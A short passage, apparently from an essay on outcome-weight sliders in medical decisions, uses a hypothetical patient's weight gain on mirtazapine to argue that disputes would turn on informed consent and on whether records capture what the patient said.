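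With outcome weights, the dispute would be about consent. If Emma gained a lot of weight on mirtazapine, the question would be whether her doctor had told her about the 50% risk and set the sliders to match her answer. A record of the final slider positions wouldn't settle that unless it also showed what she had said.
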